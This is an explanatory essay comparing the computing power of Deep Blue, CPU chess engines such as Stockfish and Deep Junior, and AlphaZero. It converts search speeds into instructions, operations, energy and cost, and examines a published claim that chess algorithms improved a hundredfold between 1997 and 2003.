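# Comparing the Compute of Deep Blue, CPU Chess Engines and AlphaZero in Common Units

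## What has to be converted, and into what

A chess engine is a program that picks a move by looking ahead through positions that could follow from the one on the board and scoring some of them. Programmers usually give an engine's speed in positions per second. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives a sustained speed of 200 million for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Twenty years later, DeepMind played its program AlphaZero against Stockfish, an open-source engine that runs on ordinary processors, and AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports speeds of 70 million positions per second for Stockfish and 80 thousand for AlphaZero.

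These speeds don't measure amounts of computing, because the work behind one position differs greatly between the three systems. Deep Blue processed most positions on custom chips, Stockfish applied handcrafted rules on a processor, and AlphaZero ran positions through a large neural network on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Ranking the systems by speed gives the wrong order of computing power, with Deep Blue, a machine from 1997, ahead of both programs from 2017. It would also imply that AlphaZero won with roughly a nine-hundredth of Stockfish's resources, which does not follow from the speeds.

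Researchers sometimes use positions per second as a proxy for computing power. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tracked the growth of computing power in several fields, measuring it in billions of arithmetic operations per second for Go but in positions per second for chess. This is tolerable as long as the programs are similar. AlphaZero differs from the others, and Thompson and colleagues mention it as an exception that focuses on evaluating positions rather than on searching deeply.

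### What a program does with a position

A node is one chess position that a search visits. The nodes form a tree because every legal move leads from one position to another. A ply is a single move by one side. With ten moves available at each turn, four plies lead to 10,000 positions and six plies to a million. No machine can follow the tree to the end of the game, so the search stops earlier and evaluates the position it has reached by calculating a score for it. The 2017 version of Stockfish did this by adding up handcrafted features such as material, king safety and pawn structure, each multiplied by a tuned weight. AlphaZero's network takes in the board and returns an estimate of the game's result and a probability for every move.

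Deep Blue and Stockfish both use alpha-beta search, a look-ahead method that skips moves already shown to be worse than a known alternative. It builds on the minimax rule, which carries scores back up the tree on the assumption that each side plays its best move. If a move leaves the queen where the opponent can safely take it, the program only needs to find that capture and can ignore the opponent's other replies. Hsu writes that alpha-beta reaches roughly twice the depth of a plain minimax search if the program examines the best moves first, but saves nothing if it examines the worst first. At the end of each line, the program usually continues through captures until the position is quiet. This quiescence search takes at least half of the computing time.

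AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and works downwards, favouring moves with few visits so far, a high probability according to the network, and good values in earlier simulations. It ends at a leaf, which the network evaluates. The value of a position is then the average of the evaluations below it, whereas alpha-beta uses the minimax. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel, while minimax carries the largest error to the top. The program therefore visits few nodes and does a lot of computation for each.

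Even between two alpha-beta engines, a node is a loose unit. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Nodes per Second* accepts the figure for comparing versions of one program and warns against comparing different engines with it, because programmers count differently. Some raise the counter when the program calls its search function, some when it calls the evaluation, and some when it makes a move on its internal board. Chessprogramming wiki gives a distortion for each habit:

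- Counting search calls tends to give a higher speed to a program that prunes many positions outright.
- Counting evaluations makes the total depend on whether the program evaluates throughout the tree or only in the quiescence search.
- Counting moves made exaggerates the difference between programs that generate only legal moves and those that check legality afterwards.

In the forum thread *Correct node counting ?*, the programmer Aaron Becker said of node counting, "I don't think there's a clear standard." H. G. Muller pointed out in *For perft nps, what is a node?* that the number of moves made is about the same as the number of positions visited in a normal search, but about 30 times higher in perft, a test that only generates moves.

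Equal position counts would not settle the comparison either, because Deep Blue's chip did more with each position than the commercial programs did. In early 1997 a hardware fault cut one of the chips to between 7 and 14 percent of its normal speed, about the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a PC of the time. Hsu reports that the slowed chip played ten games against two of the top commercial programs and won all ten. Ten games are few, but winning all of them at similar speed is hard to attribute to luck.

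### Operations, instructions and rates

A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, which have a fractional part and a movable decimal point. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Some sources count this pair as one operation, so counts can differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a database of AI models, counts the pair as two, to match how manufacturers rate their chips.

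An integer operation is one addition or multiplication on whole numbers. Deep Blue's chips, most handcrafted engines and the first generation of TPUs use integer operations, so a strict count of FLOP would leave out almost all of their computation. Epoch AI reports integer operations instead of FLOP for older models where those were the relevant operations, and doesn't adjust for the precision of the numbers. This is convenient, but it counts an operation on 8-bit integers the same as one on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which needs far more circuitry.

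An instruction is one command to a general-purpose processor. It may add two numbers, fetch a value from memory or jump to another part of the program, and on some processors a single instruction performs many additions at once. Processor speeds in the 1980s and 1990s were often given in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and old chess comparisons use the same unit. MIPS is a bad measure of speed because, as Kelly (1997) observes in the lecture notes *millions of instructions per second*, the rating depends on both the instruction set and the program. Kelly adds that a machine can get faster while its MIPS fall, because a new, more powerful instruction may replace several simple ones, so the processor executes fewer instructions and finishes sooner.

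Manufacturers tried to fix the unit by rating machines against a common reference, the VAX-11/780 minicomputer, which counted as 1 MIPS. An engineer at the company that made the VAX later measured it under a realistic load and found that it executed only 0.5 million instructions per second. Later models that executed 3 million instructions per second were therefore sold as 6-MIPS computers, according to *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook. Slater writes in an editorial on benchmarks that "VAX MIPS" had come to mean speed on one small test program, Dhrystone. A MIPS figure given without its benchmark could therefore mean instructions per second, speed relative to the VAX, or speed on Dhrystone.

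The peak rate is the most operations per second that the hardware can perform, and utilisation is the fraction of that rate that a program achieves in practice. Utilisation can be low enough to reverse a comparison based on peak rates. In 1989 Intel announced its i860 processor with peak figures that suggested a computer built on it would be more than five times faster than one built on the rival R3000. *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS* reports that the R3000 machine was about 15 percent faster on standard benchmarks.

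All of these speeds are rates, so they don't account for how long the machine ran. FLOP/s is a rate and FLOP is a quantity, but people write "FLOPS" for both, which causes a lot of confusion. Multiplying the rate by the seconds spent on a move gives the quantity per move, and adding up the moves gives the quantity per game. Training compute is also a total, usually given in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for 86,400 seconds, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. The difference between rate and quantity matters in chess because time limits vary. Kasparov's match allowed about three minutes a move and AlphaZero's match allowed one, so Deep Blue's lead over Stockfish grows from about threefold in positions per second to almost ninefold in positions per move.

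Comparing compute also requires deciding what each total includes (its accounting boundary). AlphaZero's compute per move leaves out the training that produced its network, and Deep Blue's leaves out the years of chip design.

### Five routes of conversion

Special-purpose chips execute no ordinary instructions while they search, so the usual route for them is the instruction equivalent, the number of general-purpose instructions that would reproduce the chip's work:

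instructions = nodes × instructions per node

The result depends heavily on the second factor, the number of instructions per position. Hsu wrote that one position on a Deep Blue chip would take "up to 40,000" general-purpose instructions, but later used 40,000 as the average. The true average could be far lower, especially since the chip calculated its full evaluation for only about 15 percent of positions at realistic depths. It is also unclear which instructions to count. The chip's circuits work out every possible move in parallel and then output one, which takes no extra time in hardware but which Hsu calls unacceptable in software. Imitating the circuits step by step would take many more instructions than a sensible program that found the same move, and either count could be considered the equivalent.

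For a neural network it is easier to count the arithmetic directly:

operations = evaluations × operations per evaluation

The network's structure determines the second factor. For example, a hypothetical layer that applies 3 × 3 filters to the board's 64 squares, with 64 input and 64 output channels, needs 64 × 9 × 64 × 64 multiply-adds, which is about 2.4 million, or 4.7 million FLOP. The other layers' operations are added to this. Of the five routes, this one is the most exact for what it covers, but it covers only arithmetic. A handcrafted engine spends much of its time generating moves, comparing values and looking up stored positions, so an operation count makes it appear to use almost no compute.

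If nobody has published the structure, or the program does little arithmetic, an estimate can start from the hardware:

operations = chips × peak rate × seconds × utilisation

The weak point of this method is utilisation, which people more often assume than measure. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 survey of training compute, assumed 33 percent for GPUs and 17 percent for CPUs. OpenAI also checked the method against direct counting where it could. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network, the method gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and direct counting gave 0.0054. For a large experiment in automated network design, the figures were 31 and 22. The method holds up well for training, but the same percentages may not hold for play, where a search may have to wait for one evaluation before it can choose the next position,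 leaving chips idle. If utilisation is left out, the result is an upper bound.

Energy avoids the question of what counts as an operation:

energy in joules = watts × seconds

A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, but the energy total depends on which equipment is counted. Epoch AI starts from the power of the chips, multiplies by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, and multiplies again for cooling and other losses in the building, by 1.23 for any year up to 2008 and by 1.08 for 2025. For an installation from 2008 or earlier, the total is about 2.2 times the power of the chips alone. The 1.82 comes from one modern Nvidia server, so applying it to a 1990s machine is guesswork, and a chip playing chess may not draw the power its manufacturer lists. Energy comparisons also combine hardware progress with software progress, since an unchanged program uses fewer joules on a newer chip.

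Money has the same property, and two formulas:

cost = purchase price × hours used ÷ hours of working life
cost = chips × hours × hourly rent

Adjusting for inflation then means multiplying by the price level of the chosen year divided by that of the year of purchase. Suppose a machine costs $1 million and works for four years, about 35,000 hours. An hour costs $29 and a four-hour game $114. But the 1997 version of Deep Blue played only six games. If the hypothetical machine also played six games and did nothing else, each game would account for $167,000 of its price, about 1,500 times as much. Estimates based on rental prices vary less, though Epoch AI still allowed a range of $1.50 to $3 an hour for a single Nvidia H100 chip in one of its cost estimates. Converting old prices into the cost of equal computing today adds more uncertainty, because Thompson and colleagues tried the published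 indexes of computing prices and found that none matched the actual costs of their chess and Go systems, even approximately.

### Efficiency gain at equal strength

The efficiency gain is the amount of a resource an older system needs to reach a given playing strength, divided by the amount a newer system needs to reach the same strength. The gain has to be reported with both the resource and the strength, because it depends on both.

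Take two invented engines that play equally well. The older one searches 2 million nodes per move and spends 2,000 instructions on each, 4 billion in all. The newer one searches 100,000 nodes at 20,000 instructions each, 2 billion in all. In nodes the gain is twentyfold, and in instructions it is twofold. The two figures differ by exactly the ratio of the costs per node:

gain in instructions = gain in nodes × (old instructions per node ÷ new instructions per node)

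If the compute per node had stayed the same, the last factor would be 1 and the choice of unit would not matter. Any error in the assumed compute per node makes the gain wrong by the same factor. For example, an estimate that is four times too high for the older engine makes the gain four times too high.

Playing strength is usually measured in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points higher can expect to score a fraction 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points, which is 76 percent when d = 200.

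Two historical systems rarely have the same rating, so an estimate has to include how much extra computing would close the gap. In the data of Thompson and colleagues, ten times as many positions per second went with 242 more Elo points; the Deep Blue team had planned on 200. For a gap of 300 points, the first slope implies a correction factor of 17 and the second a factor of 32. Such a slope can fail completely outside the family of programs that produced it. AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, so the slope of 242 implies that AlphaZero should have been about 700 points weaker, but AlphaZero won their match. The slopes also differ between programs. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from additional thinking time than Stockfish did, so a ratio between the two at one second per move will not hold at one minute.

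## Deep Blue: from chess positions to instructions, watts and dollars

Deep Blue did almost all of its searching on 480 identical custom chips, so its speed in instructions per second can only be an instruction equivalent, meaning the rate a general-purpose computer would need to search as fast. Its designers gave several estimates of this rate between 1995 and 1999, and the highest assumes 20 times as many instructions per position as the lowest.

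### What a chip did with one position

Hsu (1999) describes each chip as a complete chess machine. The host computer sent it a position, and the chip on its own searched the next four or five plies and ran the quiescence search beyond them.

The move generator was laid out like a chessboard, with one small circuit per square that stored the piece on it. In one clock cycle, all the pieces of the side to move sent signals along the lines on which they attack, and the circuits picked the most valuable enemy piece that a signal reached. In the next cycle, that piece's square sent signals in the reverse direction, and the circuits picked the least valuable piece that could make the capture. Two cycles therefore produced one move, usually a sensible one to try first, since a pawn taking a queen came before a queen taking a pawn. To get another move, the chip masked the ones it had already tried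 and repeated the procedure.

A separate set of circuits handled the evaluation at the same time. The fast evaluation took one cycle and added up the values of the pieces on their squares and a few other large terms, such as whether a pawn could outrun the enemy king. The chip needed a more exact value only if the result was close to the score the search was testing. It then ran the slow evaluation, which scanned the board one column at a time for features such as king safety, pins and pawn structure. This took 11 cycles, eight for the columns and three to finish.

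Most positions did not need the slow evaluation. A search that tries every move reaches many positions in which one side has simply lost a piece, and Hsu estimates that in a typical 12-ply search 60 to 90 percent of positions are off balance by more than a pawn. About half of all positions needed the slow evaluation in very shallow searches, but only about 15 percent did at realistic depths.

The average position took about 10 cycles. If 15 percent of positions needed the slow evaluation, it accounted for at most 0.15 × 11 = 1.65 of those cycles, so the chip spent most of its time on other steps. At a clock speed of 20 to 25 MHz, a cycle lasted 40 to 50 nanoseconds. A position therefore took 400 to 500 nanoseconds, and one chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second.

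### How busy the 480 chips were

Multiplying by 480 gives 0.96 to 1.2 billion positions per second, which Hsu rounds to a peak of one billion. The sustained speed of 200 million was about a fifth of that. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports a lower average of 126 million positions per second for searches longer than one minute during the match. Speed varied with the position, from about 100 million when there were long forcing sequences to close to 200 million in quiet positions, with a maximum of 330 million.

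At the lower average of 126 million positions per second, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions, compared with 36 billion at 200 million per second. This reduces Deep Blue's lead over the 2017 Stockfish in positions per move from almost ninefold to a little over fivefold.

The host was the main reason the chips fell so far short of their peak. It was an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer with 30 workstation-class processors, each controlling 16 chips. For a 12-ply search, the host searched the first eight plies in software and left the last four to the chips. The software cut off any chip search that went beyond 8,000 positions, so at 200 million positions per second the host had to start at least 25,000 chip searches every second. Campbell and colleagues identify the bottleneck as the master processor, which distributed the work to the other 29.

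The chess programmer Robert Hyatt gave a different explanation in a forum post, *Re* (2001). He claimed that the chips were busy 70 percent of the time and therefore searched about 700 million positions per second. He guessed that Hsu had reduced this to 200 million to discount positions that a single processor would not have needed to search. If he was right, the total work was 3.5 times what the 200 million figure implies. But 700 million is more than twice the highest sustained speed that Campbell and colleagues observed in the match.

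The discount he had in mind does exist, though, because parallel searches waste work. One processor often examines moves that another processor's result would have ruled out. Campbell and colleagues measured efficiency as the speedup over a single chip divided by the number of chips. For the full machine they had only indirect evidence, which suggested about 8 percent in tactical positions and 12 percent in quiet ones. At those efficiencies, 480 chips would have finished a search only about 40 to 60 times as fast as one chip.

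The chips also had no transposition table, a store of positions already searched that lets a program avoid repeating work when a different order of moves leads to the same position. The host had one for the upper part of the tree, but below that a chip could search the same position several times and count it each time. So 200 million Deep Blue positions are worth somewhat less than the same number from a program that uses a transposition table throughout.

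### From positions to instructions

Hsu's conversion multiplies the number of positions by 40,000 instructions:

1 billion positions per second × 40,000 = 40 trillion instructions per second at peak

200 million positions per second × 40,000 = 8 trillion instructions per second sustained

For a single chip, it gives 80 to 100 billion instructions per second. A year earlier, Hsu's slides for the 1998 Hot Chips conference, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, gave a wider range of 25 to 100 billion for a chip that searched 2.5 million positions per second, which works out to 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position. *Deep Blue chip talk* (Fotland, 1998), a report by an audience member, says Hsu estimated about 10,000.

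The team's earliest estimate was lower still. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) said that a general-purpose computer would need 10,000 MIPS to do the work of one chip, assuming 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position. That estimate was for the first version of the chip, which recognised about 6,400 features of a position, while the 1997 version recognised over 8,000. About a quarter more features can't explain a 13- to 20-fold increase in instructions per position.

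The table applies the different figures to the different speeds, using 2,500 for the 1995 range. Results are in trillions of instructions per second.

| Positions per second | 2,500 instructions each | 10,000 each | 40,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (peak) | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
| 200 million (sustained) | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 126 million (match average) | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.0 |

The corners of the table differ by a factor of more than 120. The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of 3 trillion lies inside it.

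The 40,000 is the least convincing of the three as an average, since Hsu first gave it as a maximum. Suppose that the maximum applies to positions that need the slow evaluation, and that the other 85 percent take r instructions each. The average is then:

0.15 × 40,000 + 0.85 × r = 6,000 + 0.85 × r

If r is 1,000, the average is 6,850. If r is 4,700, the average is about 10,000. It reaches 40,000 only if r is also 40,000, which would mean that skipping the most complicated calculation on the chip saved nothing. An average of 10,000 is therefore reasonable for a machine that needs at most 40,000 instructions for a position, and it fits Fotland's report. This doesn't prove the figure is right, because Hsu doesn't specify which positions the maximum refers to. At 10,000 instructions per position, Deep Blue sustained the equivalent of about 2 trillion instructions per second, or 1.3 trillion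 at its average speed in the match.

### What a PC program spent on a position

There is another way to estimate the cost, from the test games of early 1997 in which one faulty chip beat two commercial programs 10–0. The chip ran at 70 percent of its clock speed and at one-tenth to one-fifth of its normal efficiency, which is how Hsu arrives at 7 to 14 percent of full speed. That is between 140,000 positions per second (7 percent of 2 million) and 350,000 (14 percent of 2.5 million). The fastest PC program reached about the same speed on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro, so its cost per position was:

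180 million cycles ÷ 350,000 positions = about 510 cycles per position

180 million cycles ÷ 140,000 positions = about 1,290 cycles per position

A Pentium Pro could complete up to three instructions per cycle, though ordinary programs averaged fewer, so the upper limit is about 1,500 to 3,900 instructions per position. The Deep Blue team's 1995 assumption of 2,000 to 3,000 falls within this range, which suggests that the team was then thinking of an efficient chess program on a general-purpose computer rather than one that copied everything the chip did.

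The hardware used in these games is less certain than the arithmetic. *Murray Campbell lecture at University of Washington* (brucemo, 1997), a newsgroup post based on lecture notes, puts the PC programs on 90 MHz Pentiums and the single chip at 2 million positions per second. If the processor is the only difference, the range falls to 260 to 640 cycles. If the chip did run at 2 million positions per second, it was much faster than the PC programs, and the derivation fails because it assumes equal speeds. But the poster warned that the notes might contain mistakes, and in a reply Hyatt quoted an e-mail in which Hsu put the chip at about a tenth of its normal speed, roughly the same as the PC programs. Fotland noted a slowdown of five to ten times, which matches the efficiency loss in Hsu's article without the slower clock. The equal speeds are therefore fairly well supported, but the type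 of processor is less certain.

A position takes 510 to 1,290 cycles on a PC but 10,000 to 40,000 instructions on an imitation of Deep Blue, partly because Deep Blue's chip did more with each position. In a software program, every new evaluation feature takes time, and Campbell and colleagues point out that a better evaluation can make the program weaker if it slows the search too much. On the chip, an additional feature took up space but didn't lengthen the evaluation, so the designers could include thousands of features that a PC programmer would have had to leave out.

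The chip also used methods that are practical only in hardware. To detect a repeated position, it tracked how the current position differed from each of the last 32, whereas a program usually does one table lookup. The 1997 chip could also generate moves that attack enemy pieces, to discard irrelevant moves near the end of the search, which Hsu writes would take too much computation in software. Imitating these steps accounts for some of the extra instructions.

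The choice of per-position estimate greatly changes the total for the whole machine. If each position takes as much computation as it does in the PC program, 200 million positions per second equals the output of roughly 570 to 1,430 Pentium Pro computers. At 40,000 instructions per position, it would take nearly 15,000 of them, even if each completed three instructions in every cycle.

The PC figure understates what Deep Blue's positions were worth, because the chip beat the PC programs at about equal speed. Hsu concluded from the 10–0 result, with about 95 percent confidence, that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76 percent, and 0.76 to the tenth power is about 6 percent, so even a player with that lead would rarely win ten games in a row. In another 30 games, the PC programs faced either the single chip or Deep Blue Jr., a small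 version with up to 16 chips according to brucemo. Over all 40 games the chips scored 95 percent, which Hsu converts into a lead of 300 to 500 points depending on the rating formula.

In Thompson and colleagues' data, a tenfold increase in speed corresponds to a gain of 242 points, which allows a rough correction. A PC program that had to make up 200 points through speed alone would need to search about 6.7 times as many positions. It would then use between 3,400 and 8,600 cycles per Deep Blue position, much closer to the 10,000 instructions. This is only an indication, because the games were fast (10 to 30 minutes, according to brucemo). Hsu himself also denied that the rating lead was evidence of real playing strength, because the chips won by repeatedly exploiting the same positional weaknesses.

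### Why 11.38 GFLOPS is not Deep Blue's speed

Accounts of Deep Blue also often cite a speed of 11.38 GFLOPS (billions of floating-point operations per second). IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page on the company's history, gives this figure alongside the machine's 200 million positions per second. Together, the two numbers imply about 57 floating-point operations per position, which is less than one for each of the board's 64 squares.

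The figure of 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second comes from LINPACK, a benchmark that measures floating-point arithmetic on general-purpose processors by having a computer solve a large system of linear equations. Deep Blue's entry in TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, is *SP P2SC 120 MHz*. It lists 32 processors with a measured speed of 11.38 GFLOPS and a theoretical peak of 15.36 GFLOPS. Deep Blue ranked 259th in June 1997, a month after the match.

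Deep Blue's TOP500 peak of 15.36 GFLOPS counts only its 32 processors, not its chess chips. That is 0.48 GFLOPS per processor, or four operations per cycle at 120 MHz. TOP500 also lists an IBM SP with 256 processors of the same type and a peak of 122.88 GFLOPS, which is again 0.48 per processor. The chess chips could not have contributed to the benchmark result anyway, because they could not solve equations.

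The configuration that played also differed slightly from the benchmarked one. Campbell and colleagues describe a host with 28 processors at 120 MHz and two at 135 MHz, which would have a theoretical peak of about 14.5 GFLOPS. Accounts also differ on the number of nodes and chips. Shortly after the match, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) reported 32 nodes and 512 chips in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, while the designers and the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue II* give 30 nodes and 480 chips.

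The host's 30 processors could not have replaced the chips. Together they ran about 3.6 billion cycles per second, or 18 cycles for each of the 200 million positions searched per second, while the PC program needed at least 500 cycles per position. The host handled less than one percent of the positions, but it greatly affected the quality of play because it controlled about two-thirds of the search depth and decided which lines to extend, in some cases to about 40 plies. Counting positions, or instructions per position on the chips, gives this work almost no weight.

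### Watts

A chess chip drew about one watt, according to Hsu. It was small and slow for its time. The Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2* lists 1.5 million transistors, a quarter as many as in a Pentium II, and a 24 MHz clock. At full speed, the chip used 0.4 to 0.5 microjoules per position.

The 480 chips together drew about 480 watts. At the match average of 126 million positions per second, they used 3.8 microjoules per position, around eight times what a chip used at full speed, because they were idle most of the time. A three-minute move used 86,400 joules, or 0.024 kilowatt-hours. These energy figures are probably too high for the chips, since an idle circuit usually draws less power.

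These figures leave out the host, which probably used much more power, but TOP500 lists no power figure for the machine. As an invented example, if each of the 30 nodes drew 100 watts, the whole machine drew about 3.5 kilowatts and used 28 microjoules per position. At 300 watts per node, it drew 9.5 kilowatts and used 75 microjoules per position. The chips would account for only 5 to 14 percent of the total. Epoch AI's multiplier of about 2.2 for an installation of this age would give 1.1 kilowatts, but it comes from a server in which the main chips draw more than half of the power, while Deep Blue's chips were attached to 30 complete computers.

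The team's own writing gives a figure of 2 to 3 kilowatts, but for a machine that IBM never built. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues planned a single rack with 1,024 chips, one PowerPC-based host and a hardware table of searched positions. It would have had only one host computer and more than twice as many chips as the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, so its power figure can't be used for that machine.

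### Dollars

Deep Blue's price is harder to establish than its power. *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007), a newspaper article, states that the feat cost IBM about $5 million. Alterio gives no source or breakdown, and the figure is for the achievement as a whole, so it may include salaries, chip design and the match as well as equipment. The first version of the chip alone took over three years to design, and IBM also employed a grandmaster to work on the program.

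The cost of a chess position should not include the match's prize money or publicity value, although both help explain why IBM paid for the project. Schaeffer and Plaat report a prize fund of $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner. They also quote IBM's claim that the 1996 match had generated over $250 million of free advertising. Fotland reports that Hsu valued the publicity from Deep Blue at $2 billion.

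The hardware is difficult to price separately because IBM made it for its own use. IBM sold the host commercially, but the market price may have been well above what it cost IBM to make, and the company could use the host for other work after the match. The chips had no market price and could only play chess. Most of their cost was probably in the design, so the cost per chip is much higher when divided among 480 chips than among the thousands that a commercial product might have sold.

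If the $5 million covers the entire project, IBM spent at most that much on the hardware. The hardware then cost at most $25,000 per million positions per second at its sustained speed, or $40,000 at its average speed during the match. The $5 million comes to $143 an hour, or about $570 for a four-hour game, if spread over four years of continuous use, and $833,000 per game if spread over only the six games that the 1997 machine played.

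## Deep Junior: a hundredfold gain that rests on one conversion

In early 2003 Kasparov drew a six-game match in New York 3–3 against Deep Junior, a chess program that ran on a commercial server. Deep Junior was the multiprocessor version of Junior, which Chessprogramming wiki's *Junior* credits to Amir Ban and Shay Bushinsky. It was not an IBM program, although some accounts call it Deep Blue's successor, and it was unrelated to Deep Blue Jr., the small version of IBM's machine.

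The draw gave rise to a claim about software. Deep Junior had about one percent of Deep Blue's computing power and also held its own against Kasparov, so chess algorithms must have become a hundred times better in six years. The calculation behind it is a single division:

1.5 trillion instructions per second ÷ 15 billion instructions per second = 100

### Where the two numbers come from

The comparison comes from two signal-processing engineers, Shaw and Richards. Their 2004 paper, *Sustaining the Exponential Growth of Embedded Digital Signal Processing Capability*, argued that better algorithms had sped up computing at least as much as better hardware, and included computer chess among its examples. The 1.5 trillion for Deep Blue comes from a range of 1 to 3 trillion attributed to Moravec. Shaw and Richards picked 1.5 trillion because it made the arithmetic easy. The middle of the range,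 2 trillion, would give a gain of 133.

A later draft that circulated online for comment repeated the claim of a hundredfold gain but misprinted Deep Junior's speed as 0.15 trillion instructions per second. One reader objected that the draft's numbers gave a factor of 10. The original calculation used 15 billion (0.015 trillion), and its inputs do give a factor of 100.

The 15 billion figure also appears in *Amending Moore's Law for Embedded Applications* (Anderson, 2004), a set of conference slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The slides define the unit as billions of Dhrystone instructions per second, so the figure is a benchmark score and may differ from the rate at which the server executed instructions while playing chess. It is also a peak rate. The division therefore compares an estimate of the computing needed to imitate Deep Blue's chips with a real computer's benchmark score, and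 it assumes that both machines had about the same time for each move.

### How Moravec rated a chess machine

In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book on robots, Moravec (1998) compares computers with brains. He rates each machine or animal by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. By this rule he puts Deep Blue's chips at 3 million MIPS (3 trillion instructions per second), the top of the range that the engineers used.

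The rule doesn't specify how many instructions one chess position is worth, but we can estimate this by dividing the total of 3 trillion instructions per second by Deep Blue's speed. The result depends on which speed is used. The sustained speed of 200 million positions per second gives 15,000 instructions per position. The peak speed of one billion positions per second gives 3,000, which is close to what the Deep Blue team assumed in 1995.

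For Moravec's purpose this hardly mattered. His article *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* starts from the retina, which processes about ten images of a million points each second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per point:

100 instructions × 1 million points × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which makes it equivalent to 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS is 3 percent of that, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with about 3 percent efficiency. The efficiency would have been 0.5 percent if Deep Blue ran 0.5 trillion instructions per second, and 8 percent if it ran 8 trillion. Either figure would have supported Moravec's argument about as well, and the difference is small on his chart, where each vertical division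 is a factor of a thousand. But the same uncertainty changes the estimate of a hundredfold gain by a factor of sixteen.

The rule has a deeper problem as a measure of software progress, because the smallest computer that can mimic a chess machine depends on the best program available. If Deep Junior did play as well as Deep Blue, then by 2003 a computer running 15 billion instructions per second could mimic Deep Blue's play. Strictly applied, the rule would lower Deep Blue's rating to 15 billion, and the gain would disappear. To measure any gain, one has to base Deep Blue's rating on either the software of 1997 or the number of instructions needed to copy the chip's method, and these give different results.

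Moravec also rates Deep Blue's general-purpose host computer at a thousand MIPS. That is probably too low for 30 processors that together ran 3.6 billion cycles per second. But even at three instructions per cycle, the host would have had less computing power than Deep Junior's server. So the entire hundredfold gain comes from the instructions assigned to the chess chips.

### The gain at different costs per position

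The table divides Deep Blue's instruction equivalent by Deep Junior's 15 billion, using six values for the number of instructions per position. The last column uses Deep Blue's lower average speed during the match.

| Instructions per Deep Blue position | Total at 200 million positions per second | Gain | Gain at 126 million positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 8 trillion | 533 | 336 |
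| 15,000 (from Moravec's 3 trillion) | 3 trillion | 200 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 2 trillion | 133 | 84 |
| 7,500 (from the 1.5 trillion) | 1.5 trillion | 100 | 63 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 trillion | 33 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 trillion | 13 | 8 |

The estimate of 10,000 is the most reasonable for imitating the chip, and it gives a gain close to the published one. The match is partly luck, because nobody derived the 1.5 trillion figure from that estimate.

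The last row is for a reader who thinks a Deep Blue position should cost about what a PC program of 1997 spent on one, roughly 1,000 processor cycles. It treats a cycle as one instruction, which is too low for the processors involved. Counting cycles on both sides avoids this, but requires a clock speed for Deep Junior's server. The nearest documented machine is the one that Deep Fritz, a rival program, used against the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Lejeune, in *Which CPUs was used against Kramnik in 2002 ?*, quotes an e-mail from the program's publisher that describes a Compaq computer with eight 900 MHz processors. Anderson plots Deep Fritz and Deep Junior as a single "chess server", so the two machines were probably similar. The gain in cycles is then:

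(200 million × 1,000) ÷ (8 × 900 million) = 28

The low end is therefore nearer 30 than 13, if the stand-in is a fair one.

On another slide, Anderson gives Deep Blue's speed as 40 trillion operations per second, which is Hsu's peak figure. Dividing that by the 15 billion from the same slides gives a higher gain, almost 2,700-fold. Anderson doesn't make this division, and warns that the shares of hardware and algorithms may be hard to quantify "even when all necessary data are available".

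The choice also determines whether chess supports Shaw and Richards's argument. According to Anderson, hardware had historically improved fourfold every three years, which is sixteenfold in six years. A hundredfold gain from algorithms would far exceed that, halving the computing needed for a given strength every 11 months, while a 13-fold gain would fall slightly short, halving it every 19 months.

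The engineers' other examples don't have this difficulty. Shaw and Richards report that, for one class of equations on a 64 × 64 × 64 grid, successive methods cut the number of operations by a factor of about 300,000 between 1945 and 1985. Every method solved the same equations with the same kind of operations, whereas in chess both the operations and the quality of the answer changed between the two machines.

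### Positions, watts and dollars

Counting positions avoids the need to know the compute per position, but Deep Junior's search speed is uncertain. Slashdot's *Humankind Makes Last Stand Against Machine*, which relays a newspaper report from the start of the match, says only that the program evaluated fewer moves than Deep Blue. The Deep Fritz server again gives an approximate value. The e-mail that Lejeune quotes reports an observed speed of 3.5 million positions per second and says the technician who installed the program was only moderately pleased with it. The match's website had advertised 6 million, according to the forum post *Is there any official information about that on the Internet ?*.

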